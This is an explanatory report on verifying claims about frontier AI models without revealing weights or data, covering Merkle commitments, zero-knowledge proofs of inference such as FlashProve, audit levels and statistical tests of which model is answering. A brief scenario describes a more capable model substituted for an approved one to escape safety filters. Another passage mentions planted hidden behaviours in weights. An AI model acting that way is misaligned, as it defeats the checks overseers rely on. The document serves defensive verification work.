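# What privacy-preserving verification can and cannot establish about frontier AI development

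## The claims, the parties and the basic tools

Privacy-preserving verification of AI means checking a developer's claims about its models without taking possession of the models, data or code. For example, a developer might claim that its newest model was trained within a legal limit on computing, that it was trained only on permitted data, that it passed a test for dangerous biological knowledge, and that this same model now answers customers. The developer will usually refuse to hand over everything an outsider would need to check these claims directly, often for good reason, so researchers look for other evidence that would convince the outsider.

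In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call the party that makes a claim the prover and the party that checks it the verifier, terms borrowed from computer security. The prover is usually the developer, though under a treaty it may be a government. The verifier may be an auditor, a regulator, a customer or a rival state.

### What a developer makes, and why it keeps it back

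A current AI model is a large network of simple calculating units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. During training, software feeds the model examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce later errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a second stage then refines the model for particular uses. During inference, chips run the finished model, using its weights to compute an answer to a question.

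Training is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* cites the report's estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. A single chip sustaining 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many, and 20,000 such chips would take about 58 days. Training on this scale occupies buildings and draws power, which is one reason so many verification proposals start from computing.

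Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone who copies the file containing its weights has the model. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes companies' fear of losing the insights behind their advantage and states' fear of exposing weak points in their industrial or military systems. Baker and colleagues treat the location of data centres as less sensitive than weights and algorithms, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more cautious, warning in *Verification of Frontier AI* that even location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic information.

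*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, by Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, identifies four problems with showing everything to a trusted auditor. An auditor who receives a file can copy it. The fact the auditor needs usually comes with others the auditor does not need, just as a barman checking a customer's age on a driver's licence also sees their height and eye colour. The sender may have edited the file beforehand. Finally, a trusted auditor who sees everything becomes another party that somebody has to watch.

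Verifiers also have information to protect. Harack notes that a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may contain information that nobody should publish, and a developer that reads the questions in advance can train the model to pass the test.

### Commitments and Merkle trees

Cryptographic hash functions are an old remedy for the edit problem, and they take little computation. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that give the same one. A developer that publishes a file's hash on Monday therefore cannot pass off a different file as the original on Friday. The published string is called a commitment. In practice, the prover mixes random characters into the file before hashing it, because otherwise anyone who guessed the contents could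 hash the guess and compare.

A training set may hold millions of files, and the verifier may want to look at only a few. A Merkle tree handles this with a single commitment. With four files it looks like this:

```
                root
              /      \
          h12          h34
         /   \        /   \
       h1     h2    h3     h4
       |      |     |      |
    file 1  file 2 file 3 file 4
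```

Here h1 is the hash of file 1, h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 joined together, h34 is made the same way from h3 and h4, and the root is the hash of h12 and h34 joined together. The prover publishes only the root. Later the verifier asks for file 3, and the prover hands it over along with h4 and h12. The verifier hashes the file to get h3, hashes h3 and h4 together to get h34, then hashes h12 and h34 together and compares the result with the published root. If the prover had changed even one comma in file 3, every hash above it would be different and the result would not match. The prover does not have to hand over files 1, 2 or 4. Checking one file out of four takes two extra hashes from the prover, and checking one out of a million takes only about twenty.

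Spot checks on such a record can be surprisingly effective, unless cheating is very rare. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose hashing all the traffic that enters and leaves a data centre. They calculate that 3,200 checks would expose misreporting of 0.1% of records with 96% confidence, however much traffic there was. But the same number of checks would miss a single forbidden file among a million more than 99% of the time.

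The root in the example commits the developer to four files, but it gives the verifier no reason to believe that the developer trained on those files or used no others. Opening file 3 also revealed its contents to the verifier.

### Proofs about hidden files

Zero-knowledge proofs deal with the last of these problems. They let a prover convince a verifier that a committed file has some property without revealing the file. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), for example, the verifier knows the model's architecture, a set of test texts, a commitment to the weights and a claimed score, but cannot see the weights or any intermediate results of the calculation. The prover must show that the committed weights produce that score on those texts.

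A proof system of this kind needs three properties, which Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, define along these lines:

- **Completeness.** If the claim is true and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier accepts (with high probability, in some systems).
- **Soundness.** If the claim is false, a cheating prover has only a tiny chance of getting it accepted.
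- **Zero knowledge.** The verifier learns nothing about the hidden material beyond the truth of the claim.

Completeness means that an honest developer whose committed weights score 71 can prove it. Soundness prevents a developer whose weights score 64 from proving a score of 71. Zero knowledge hides the weights but not the score, since the score is the claim. For audits, *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) uses a stronger condition called knowledge soundness, which means that a prover who convinces the verifier must actually have weights that fit the claim. Without it, the proof might establish only that such weights exist, not that the prover has them.

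*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to the dataset and the weights, and proves that the weights came from training on that dataset, before auditors ask their questions. This order prevents the developer from choosing files to suit the questions.

### Where a proof stops

All of this concerns computations on committed values, meaning data or weights that the prover has already fixed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts existing proof systems into those that certify an output, the steps of training or some property of training, and all three kinds start from committed values. Many policy questions concern facts outside these computations. A developer can prove that every file in a committed dataset carries a label reading "licensed", but this doesn't show that the publisher ever agreed to a licence. A proof can also establish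 a model's score on a weapons test, but someone still has to judge whether a low score means that the model would be of little use to a real attacker.

Chiesa and colleagues formalise part of this boundary by studying checks that depend on an outside source, such as a physician's judgement or a laboratory experiment. In one of their examples, a company claims to have designed a drug molecule and wants to keep its structure secret. A partner could test the claim in a laboratory, but the laboratory would need a sample, which would reveal the structure. They prove that no general method can make all such checks zero-knowledge, even if both sides are allowed much more computing time than the check itself would take. Their proof uses an idealised source that gives random answers, so the result may not apply to a particular real check.

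They also prove that this problem can be avoided if the outside source signs each answer cryptographically. The prover can then show in zero knowledge that the signed answers support the claim. The verifier has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results and to guard its signing key. That seems reasonable in many cases, but cryptography on the developer's side cannot remove the need for that trust.

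Verifying every technical fact does not establish that a limit serves its purpose. Baker and colleagues observe that a verifier may be certain that training took fewer than a given number of operations and still need a separate analysis of whether that limit addresses the danger that worried policymakers.

### Four things to establish

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task for rules on large-scale AI into four subgoals. They define large-scale AI as work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. The first two subgoals concern declared work, which the prover has reported, and the last two concern everything else.

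- **1.A:** The declared models and outputs came about as the prover claims.
- **1.B:** The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require.
- **2.A:** The declared work accounts for all large-scale use of the known data centres.
- **2.B:** There are no hidden data centres or other large collections of chips.

1.A and 1.B are separate because a prover can break a rule and report it accurately. For example, a developer might truthfully declare training data that includes forbidden biological sequences and hope that nobody checks it. The declaration would pass 1.A because it is accurate, but fail 1.B because the data breaks the rule.

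If all four subgoals are met, no large-scale work can have broken the rules. A cheating prover will target the subgoal that is easiest to evade, so a regime that catches 95% of violations under three subgoals and 30% under the fourth will catch roughly 30% overall. The real rate may be even lower, because small violations under several subgoals can add up to a large one.

A narrower claim takes less to verify. The developer in the opening example made a claim about one named model, and 1.A and 1.B provide most of what the verifier needs to check it. If the developer had also claimed that it was training nothing else of that size, the verifier would need 2.A and 2.B as well, which take much more work.

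### Who is asking

A customer's questions are typically narrow. Bluemke and colleagues ask whether the predictions really come from the model that the auditors examined, and Harack adds the question of whether the provider is copying the customer's data. On the first question, *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a customer who would receive the output, a commitment to the model, and a proof that links the two. The customer does not need to know about the developer's other data centres, but does need evidence that arrives with the answers and costs little.

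A domestic regulator, or an auditor working in its place, can demand documents and question staff. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, grade audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks querying the model and largely takes the company's word for the rest. They very loosely estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000. Such an audit can find glaring failures but not an undisclosed training run or deliberate concealment. The next level takes months and adds samples of logs and records of how the company allocated its computing, but the auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them. Auditing in the United States is at an early stage. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed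 to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits.

A rival state has to assume that it is being deceived, possibly with the host government's help. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether each side can tell that the other is complying. Brundage and colleagues reserve their highest level for this setting. It includes unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams and destructive testing of sample chips for signs of tampering. The rival also has to doubt the tools. Harack considers confidential computing, in which a chip runs a calculation sealed off from the machine's owner, probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against a great power.

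A rival may not accept a neutral inspector's summary. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China would each run their own verification effort, and the joint technical body would pass everything it learned to both. Any secret that reached the inspectors would then reach the other side, so it is even more important to decide exactly what they need to see. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, accordingly treats turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims as a separate task.

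### Seven claims

The developer in the opening example made claims about computing, data, a test result and the deployed model. Regulators and rival states also want to know about undeclared runs, the developer's intent and what people do with the model afterwards.

| Claim | What the developer asserts | What a verifier would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used | Training took less than a stated number of FLOP. | A record of the training run that leads to the final weights, with enough detail to calculate the FLOP, and grounds for believing that no unreported run contributed. |
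| Model identity | The model now answering customers is the one the auditors examined. | A commitment to the examined weights, and evidence that ties the answers, or a random sample of them, to that commitment. |
| Evaluation results | The model passed a given test. | Evidence that the agreed test ran in full on the committed model, under known settings, and that the developer had not prepared the model for the questions. |
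| Data provenance | Training used only permitted data. | A commitment to the whole training set, evidence that training used that set and nothing more, and confirmation of the permissions from whoever granted them. |
| Undeclared runs | There was no other large training run. | An account of what every known chip was doing, and grounds for ruling out chips that nobody reported. |
| Intent | The developer has no plan to evade the rules or misuse the model. | Evidence of what people inside the organisation meant to do: messages, records of decisions, testimony, conduct over time. |
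| Downstream use | People are not using the model to cause harm. | Evidence of what users did with the outputs after receiving them, and of what happens on any copy of the weights outside the developer's control. |

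## Cryptographic proofs that a given model produced an output, and what they cost

A customer who queries a model over the internet cannot see which weights produced the reply. The provider may have passed the question to a cheaper model, or an intruder may have altered the reply on the server. *FlashProve* (Blanco, 2026) relays another scenario from Anthropic, in which a more capable model runs in place of the approved one and passes for it, escaping the safety filters that would otherwise apply. The text may read well in all of these cases, so its quality is weak evidence of where it came from.

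A provider can answer such doubts with a zk-SNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that someone carried out a computation correctly, which is quick to check. For a single reply, it proves only that the weights behind a published commitment yield that reply when given that prompt. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that produces such proofs for a model with 400 billion parameters.

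### From one reply to a list of equations

The provider commits to the weights before it serves any users. Proof systems built on hash functions usually have the provider expand the weights with an error-correcting code before building the Merkle tree, so that changing one weight alters a large share of the expanded file. A verifier who opens a few random positions will then almost certainly detect the change.

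A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the chip turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through dozens of layers. Each layer multiplies the lists by grids of weights, called matrices, and applies simple functions to the results. The last layer scores every possible next token. The prover records all these steps in a trace and must show that each step follows from the one before and that the weights in the trace match the commitment.

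Each step becomes an equation over a finite field, a number system that wraps around at a prime number. In the field with 101 elements, 60 + 50 = 9, because 110 is 9 more than 101. Division is also exact, so nothing needs rounding. Half of 1 is 51, because 2 × 51 = 102, which wraps to 1. Real systems use far larger fields. The whole method depends on the fact that two different short formulas can agree at only a few points.

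### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

Suppose the prover claims that A times B equals C:

```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
```

Redoing the product takes eight multiplications. The top left entry, for example, is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The verifier can instead pick two random numbers, such as 2 and 3, and multiply both sides of the claim by that pair. B times (2, 3) is (28, 38), and A times (28, 38) is (104, 236). C times (2, 3) is also (104, 236), so the claim passes. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, C times (2, 3) would have been (104, 239). The check would miss that error only if the second random number were 0, which practically never happens in a field with billions of billions of elements.

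The random check took twelve multiplications, so it saves no work for matrices this small. But the number of multiplications needed to redo the product grows with the cube of the matrix's width, while the number needed for the check grows only with the square. With 4,096 rows and columns, redoing the product takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check takes about 50 million.

This check still requires the verifier to read B, which holds the secret weights. The sumcheck protocol removes that requirement. Label the rows and columns 0 and 1, and write each matrix as a formula that gives the right entry at each position:

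```
A(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y
B(y, z) = 5 + 2y + z
C(x, z) = 19 + 24x + 3z + 4xz
```

A(1, 0) is 3, the entry in A's second row and first column. The formulas also have values at points where the matrices have no entries, so the verifier can check the product at a random point, say x = 2 and z = 3. C(2, 3) is 100. If the product is right, A(2, 0) × B(0, 3) + A(2, 1) × B(1, 3) must also equal 100.

The prover saves the verifier from doing this addition by sending the formula for the terms, 40 + 18y + 2y². The verifier checks that the formula's values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are 40 and 60, add up to 100. It then picks another random value, say y = 4, where the formula gives 144. To check this, the verifier needs just one value from each matrix. A(2, 4) is 9 and B(4, 3) is 16, and 9 × 16 = 144.

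A prover who had written 51 would have to show that the formula adds up to 106. The true formula adds up to 100, so the prover would have to send a false one, such as 43 + 18y + 2y². At y = 4 the false formula gives 147, but the matrices give 144, which exposes the error. Two different formulas of this kind agree at no more than two values of y, so if y is chosen at random from a large field, a cheating prover has almost no chance of escaping detection.

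With 4,096 columns, the sum has 4,096 terms. Each round halves the number of terms, so the protocol takes twelve rounds, and the prover sends three numbers in each. At the end the verifier again needs one value from each matrix. The value for B comes from opening the commitment to the weights, with random masking so that the opening reveals nothing about them. The value for A depends on the previous layer's output, so it becomes the claim to check in that layer, and the verifier works back layer by layer to the prompt. This method of chaining sumchecks through layers is called GKR, after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. Shahabi's *GKR for LLM Inference Proving* describes it as a natural fit for neural networks because they already come in layers.

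### Looking up the rest in a table

Between matrix products, a model rounds numbers, takes exponentials and sets small values to zero. None of these operations has a short formula in a finite field. The prover and verifier therefore agree on a table of permitted input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair in the trace appears in the table.

Take a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, for inputs from −2 to 2. Its table has five rows: (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Suppose the trace used (−1, 0) once and (2, 2) twice. A random mixing rule turns the pair (−1, 0) into a single number *s* and the pair (2, 2) into a single number *t*. For a random number α, the prover then shows that

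1/(α − *s*) + 1/(α − *t*) + 1/(α − *t*) = 1/(α − *s*) + 2/(α − *t*)

The left side has a term for each use in the trace, and the right side has a term for each row of the table, multiplied by the number of times the trace used that row. A false pair such as (−1, 3) would add a term to the left side that matches no row of the table, so the two sides would differ for nearly every α. Both sides are sums, so the sumcheck protocol can handle them too. The code repository for *DeepProve*, a proof system from Lagrange Labs, describes this combination of sumchecks and lookups and applies it from reading the tokens through choosing the next one.

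In the protocol described so far, the verifier picks random numbers during an exchange with the prover. The prover can replace this exchange with a proof file by taking each number from a hash of everything sent up to that point. Changing an earlier message changes all the later numbers, so the prover cannot see a number first and then adjust the claim to fit it. FlashProve uses the hash function BLAKE2 and runs about 2,000 sumchecks for one inference, according to *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026). To check the proof, the customer needs the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof file. The customer's computer recomputes the hashes, checks the equations and the openings, and accepts or rejects the proof.

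### Why a proof costs more than the answer

In ordinary inference, a chip multiplies 4-, 8- or 16-bit numbers in circuits built for that purpose, uses the result in the next step and then overwrites it. A prover has to keep the trace, encode and hash much of it, and go over it several more times for the sumchecks. The random numbers must come from a very large range so that cheating has almost no chance of succeeding. A calculation that began with 8-bit numbers therefore continues with much longer ones, which AI chips have no special circuits for.

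Matrix products make up most of the computation in ordinary inference, and sumcheck handles them best because the extra proving work grows more slowly than the work of computing the product. Rounding and exponentials take a chip very little computation, but each one adds an entry to the trace that the prover must look up in a table.

### What changes when decimals become integers

Models normally run on decimals of limited precision, and the chip rounds after each operation, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services can give different answers to the same question even at the setting where the model should always choose its top-scoring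 token.

A proof needs one definite answer, so the designer multiplies the model's decimals by a fixed scale, rounds them to integers and sets a rule for every later rounding. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) converts the constants inside the model's functions as well as the weights. In a practitioner's guide to these protocols, Amaya warns that problems usually arise in the accumulators, the running totals inside a matrix product. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers can give 16,129, and 4,096 such products can add up to about 66 million. If the total exceeds the size of the proof's finite field, it wraps around and the equation holds for the wrong number.

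The proof therefore shows that an integer version of the model, under these rounding rules, gives this token the highest score. If the provider served a decimal version, the two versions will sometimes choose different tokens, most often when the top two scores are nearly equal, and an honest provider will then be unable to prove a genuine answer. The verifier could accept any token that scores close to the top, but a cheating provider could exploit the same margin. Alternatively, the provider could serve the integer version, in which case an auditor should test that version too, since rounding may have changed the model's behaviour.

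Many services also choose tokens partly at random to make the text more varied, so a proof that the reply used the top-scoring token doesn't work for them. The provider would have to fix its random numbers in advance and prove that it used them.

### The record so far

*The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, January 2023) studied the resources needed to prove inference. In 2024, the system ZKML produced proofs for image models and a reduced version of the small language model GPT-2, and zkLLM proved an inference by a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) aimed to prove language-model inference more efficiently, motivated by the risk that a dishonest provider would run a smaller model than it claimed.

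In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) still put the computation needed for zero-knowledge proving at thousands of times that of plain inference. A month later, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* cited proving times of hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. Both papers propose checks that need less computation. At the *AViD Workshop 2026*, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described how several groups had reduced the overhead of zero-knowledge proving over two years.

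The recent figures are much better, though they measure different things:

| System | Model | Reported speed | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | One inference in under 15 minutes | Whole inference |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3 | About 86 tokens a minute | Token reading through to choice of next token |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 1,000 tokens in 14.3 hours | One DGX Spark, a desktop machine |
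| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens a second | One H100, sequences of 16,000 tokens |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 110 tokens a second | One H100, batches of 24 requests of 1,024 tokens |

The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a speed of about one and a half tokens a second.

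Attestable is an Israeli start-up with 15 employees. CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI* reports that its three founders are mathematicians and that the company claims a mathematical breakthrough. Its claimed speed of 53 tokens a second on the Gemma model looks plausible beside FlashProve's. If Gemma uses all its 31 billion parameters for every token, that is slightly less work per second than FlashProve does on Maverick, which uses only 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token. But noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable has not declared which proof system it uses. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether its proofs are sound or tell which steps of the inference they cover, so the speed is best treated as an early company claim.

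### How FlashProve reached its figures

Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone can download. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), the fullest account of the technical report, describes how the team took a version published by somebody else, which stored each weight in 4 bits (16 levels), and converted it to integers. Committing to these weights took about 39 minutes. One commitment covers about 16 million requests, so it adds very little time per request (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*).

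Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. In its mixture-of-experts layers, a small component called a router picks one of 128 blocks of weights, the "experts", for each token, and one further expert always runs. FlashProve's trace records only the experts that ran, so the work of proving scales with the 17 billion active parameters rather than the full 400 billion. The proof also covers the router's choice, without revealing which expert it picked. If the proof left this choice out, a provider could send every token to the wrong expert.

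The weights take up about 232 GB and the H100 has 80 GB of memory, so they stay in the host computer's memory and the chip loads them a segment at a time. A single request takes about 58 seconds to prove, while a batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds, or 9.3 seconds each, partly because the whole batch shares the random queries that check the commitment. Razzaq reports 123 tokens a second for batches of 64, but Anthropic's guide says that setting is unreliable on 80 GB cards.

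The figure of 110 tokens a second counts every token in the 1,024-token windows, including the prompt. In the main test, each proof checked only the first output token after the prompt. The team also tried checking every token of the reply and found no measurable difference in proving time, which makes sense because the trace has to pass through all the tokens anyway. Counting only the reply tokens checked in that second test, the speed was 39.1 tokens a second. This lower figure is the better starting point for a customer estimating how fast a provider could prove its replies.

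Each FlashProve proof is 18.78 MB, which is thousands of times larger than the text it covers but tiny compared with the model's weights. VerInf's proof for the same model was 93.6 GB and took 17.7 hours to check on 20 processor cores. Checking a FlashProve proof takes about 17 seconds with 24 processor threads and no graphics chip. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that a single thread takes only about 21 seconds, so an ordinary computer would be enough.

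### The Lean verifier

Anthropic's model Claude did much of the work on FlashProve. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the team turned to machine-checked proofs because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The team stated the system's completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a mathematical argument. 杨 counts six top-level statements written by human experts, with nearly 400 MB of Lean beneath them.

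Proofs can be checked with a fast verifier written in C++, meant for everyday use, or a slower one written in Lean, which accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The two agreed on every test proof, but testing cannot show that they would agree on every possible forgery, so a party with a lot at stake may prefer to run the slow one as well.

Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the system's paper, Lean protocol and running code match. Somebody still has to judge whether the Lean statements express the right guarantees. The prover's code isn't formally checked. A bug there should not let a false claim past a sound verifier, but it could break the random masking that hides the weights, so the unchecked code is a greater risk to the developer than to the customer.

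### Limits of the prototype

Constantin quotes Anthropic describing the work as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". A request can hold no more than 1,024 tokens for the prompt and reply together, or perhaps 750 English words. Many everyday conversations and almost any work on a codebase would exceed that limit. Blanco notes that the model must also be a mixture of experts. The provider has to cooperate and to calculate in a way that the integer model can reproduce.

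The proof also arrives after the reply. To avoid keeping customers waiting, FlashProve lets the provider send the reply at once, and separate hardware later repeats the calculation from a full record and makes the proof. In the meantime, the customer may act on a reply that an intruder has altered. If the intruder used the reply to smuggle out secrets, they will already have leaked by the time anyone finds out.

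### Seventy-two times what?

Most coverage says FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much computing time as ordinary inference. Constantin compares it with running the model normally, and Razzaq with plain inference in vLLM, a popular program for serving models. 孙 specifies that the comparison is with the prefill stage, in which the model reads a whole prompt in one pass. As a baseline, Anthropic ran an 8-bit decimal version of Maverick in vLLM on eight H100s. Per chip, proving took about 72 times as long for the same requests, and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load tested.

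Prefill is the natural comparison for the proof, because the prover also handles all the tokens of a finished exchange at once. The figures imply that vLLM processed about 24,600 tokens in three seconds of one chip's time, whereas writing a reply token by token takes considerably longer per token. For a service that mostly writes long replies, proving would therefore take less than 72 times the chip time of serving. But a provider that proved each request separately would lose the benefit of batching, and the multiple would rise to about 450.

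杨 puts FlashProve's speed-up over earlier proofs at 5,500 times, roughly the ratio of VerInf's 14.3 hours to FlashProve's 9.3 seconds per request. But VerInf ran on a desktop machine, while FlashProve ran on a data-centre chip in batches of 24. 孙 points out that the proof tasks also differed. The improvement is large, but some of it comes from better hardware.

### Proving a sample of the answers

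Few customers would pay 72 times the price for every answer, but a provider could prove only a random sample. Proving 1% of requests would add 72% to the cost of serving, and proving 0.1% would add about 7%.

If a provider substitutes a cheaper model for 1% of its answers, 460 random checks have only about a 1% chance of missing every substitution (0.99^460). For a service with a million short requests a day, 460 proofs would add about 3% to the cost. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 would generate them in about 75 minutes. The verifier would download 8.6 GB and spend a little over two hours checking the proofs.

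The provider must fix its answers before anyone draws the sample, or it could run the proper model only for the chosen requests. Replies that customers already hold are fixed. A regulator who holds none could require the provider to publish the root of a Merkle tree over the day's exchanges, and only then choose the random numbers that select the sample. The regulator would also need a way to check whether the provider left any exchanges out of the tree, perhaps by asking customers for theirs. A missing proof has to count as a failure, or the provider could withhold any proof that would expose it.

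Sampling usually misses rare tampering. If an intruder altered 100 answers out of a million, the 460 checks would miss all of them more than 95% of the time. Even proving 1% of all requests, at 72% extra cost, would miss them 37% of the time. Sampling is therefore a good way to police a provider that routinely cuts corners, since doing so is profitable only if it happens often. A customer who worries about one particular answer, such as a security review of an important program, would do better to pay for a proof of that answer. Statistical tests of a model's identity cost far less than either method but give weaker assurance.

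### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof links a reply to a commitment, but someone must still establish that the commitment is to the model the verifier has in mind. Amaya observes that which file counts as the official version of a large model is surprisingly negotiable. The same model may exist in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit forms, each with a different fingerprint. For an open model like Maverick, a third party can download the weights and recompute the commitment, provided that the provider discloses any random values it mixed in. With a secret model, the provider could commit to weights that are cheaper to run from the start, advertise them under the better model's name, and produce a valid proof for every answer. To prevent this, the auditors who examined the model must record its commitment and have grounds for believing that it matches what they examined. A proof of a test score against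 the same commitment could provide part of that evidence.

The verifier also needs to check which prompt the proof covers, because providers commonly add instructions that the customer never sees. A proof that covers only the customer's words describes a computation the provider did not run. If the proof also covers the hidden instructions, the verifier needs some assurance about what they contain.

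A proof also does not show what else the provider's chips were doing. Anthropic suggests that regulators could ask a company to prove the inference it ran over a given period, as evidence that it was using its hardware to serve customers. 孙 explains that such proofs establish that the inference happened but cannot rule out that the company was training another model at the same time.

Anthropic also proposes that a company could prove, before releasing a piece of software, that a particular model spent at least a million tokens looking for flaws in it and found none. The proof would establish that the search took place, but readers would still have to judge whether the model was good at finding flaws. Such proofs also don't show that a model is safe, since a provider can prove its outputs just as easily if the committed weights give dangerous advice or contain a hidden behaviour that someone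 planted during training.

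## Statistical tests of which model is answering

Statistical tests require less computation than a proof and give the verifier only a probability that the right model answered, but some of them work without the provider's help. They work because two different models usually produce different text, or at least compute different numbers while producing the same text.

Some providers appear to cheat. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models at lower prices and without regional limits. Their performance often differed significantly from that of the official services. A provider can save money by running a smaller model or a quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits. A 4-bit copy of a 16-bit model needs about a quarter of the memory and produces almost the same text, so it is a tempting substitute and a good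 test of any detection method.

### Comparing answers with a reference model

Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models could often name their developer but almost never their size or precision, and that one line of hidden instructions made other models claim to be Llama. Checking for identical replies fails too. Across 100 queries, no commercial service's replies all matched those of a local copy, even with both set to choose the top-scoring token, because different machines round numbers differently. The auditor therefore has to compare how often each answer appears.

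Suppose a model answers "yes" to some question 50% of the time and its quantised copy does so 60% of the time. The auditor collects *n* answers from the provider and *n* from a trusted copy. Even if both run the same model, the two shares of "yes" will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.71/√*n*. To keep false alarms to 1%, the auditor raises the alarm only when the shares differ by more than 2.58 standard deviations. For a 90% chance of catching the quantised copy, the true gap of 0.10 must exceed that threshold by another 1.28 standard deviations:

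0.10 = (2.58 + 1.28) × 0.71/√*n*

This gives *n* ≈ 750 answers from each side. An auditor who holds the weights can generate almost unlimited reference answers, which removes the chance variation on that side and halves the number needed from the provider to about 375.

A provider can make the substitution much harder to detect by mixing models. If only a fifth of the answers come from the quantised copy, the gap shrinks to 0.02 and *n* grows 25-fold, to nearly 19,000. When Cai and colleagues drew 20% of the replies from an 8-bit copy of a large Llama model, their test raised the alarm about 5% of the time, which was its false-alarm rate.

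Real tests use many prompts and whole replies. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent the provider 100 ordinary prompts, once each, and generated 100 replies to each prompt with a local copy of the genuine model. They scored every reply by how unlikely its words were under the genuine model, then ranked the provider's reply among the local ones. If the provider runs the genuine model, its reply is equally likely to land at any rank, so clustering among the 100 ranks suggests that the provider is running a different model.

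The test allowed 5% false alarms, and the share of substituted replies varied from none to all. Averaged over that range, the test caught hidden instructions to ignore safety rules 86% to 90% of the time and 4-bit copies 39% to 64% of the time. It caught 8-bit copies only 5% to 13% of the time, barely better than chance. Classifiers that read the text also struggle more with similar models. Cai and colleagues cite accuracy of about 98% in telling different models apart and 80% in telling large and small models of one family apart, but their own classifiers did no better than random guessing on 8-bit copies.

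The simple comparison requires only a trusted service that supplies reference answers. The ranking test also uses the genuine model's internal scores, so in practice the auditor must have the weights. Anyone can get the weights of an open model, but giving an auditor the weights of a secret model would reveal what privacy-preserving verification is meant to protect.

### Keeping only a fingerprint

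An auditor who doesn't hold the weights can record how the genuine service behaves and check later whether it has changed. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two tokens tie for the top score. Because of rounding noise, the service sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie.

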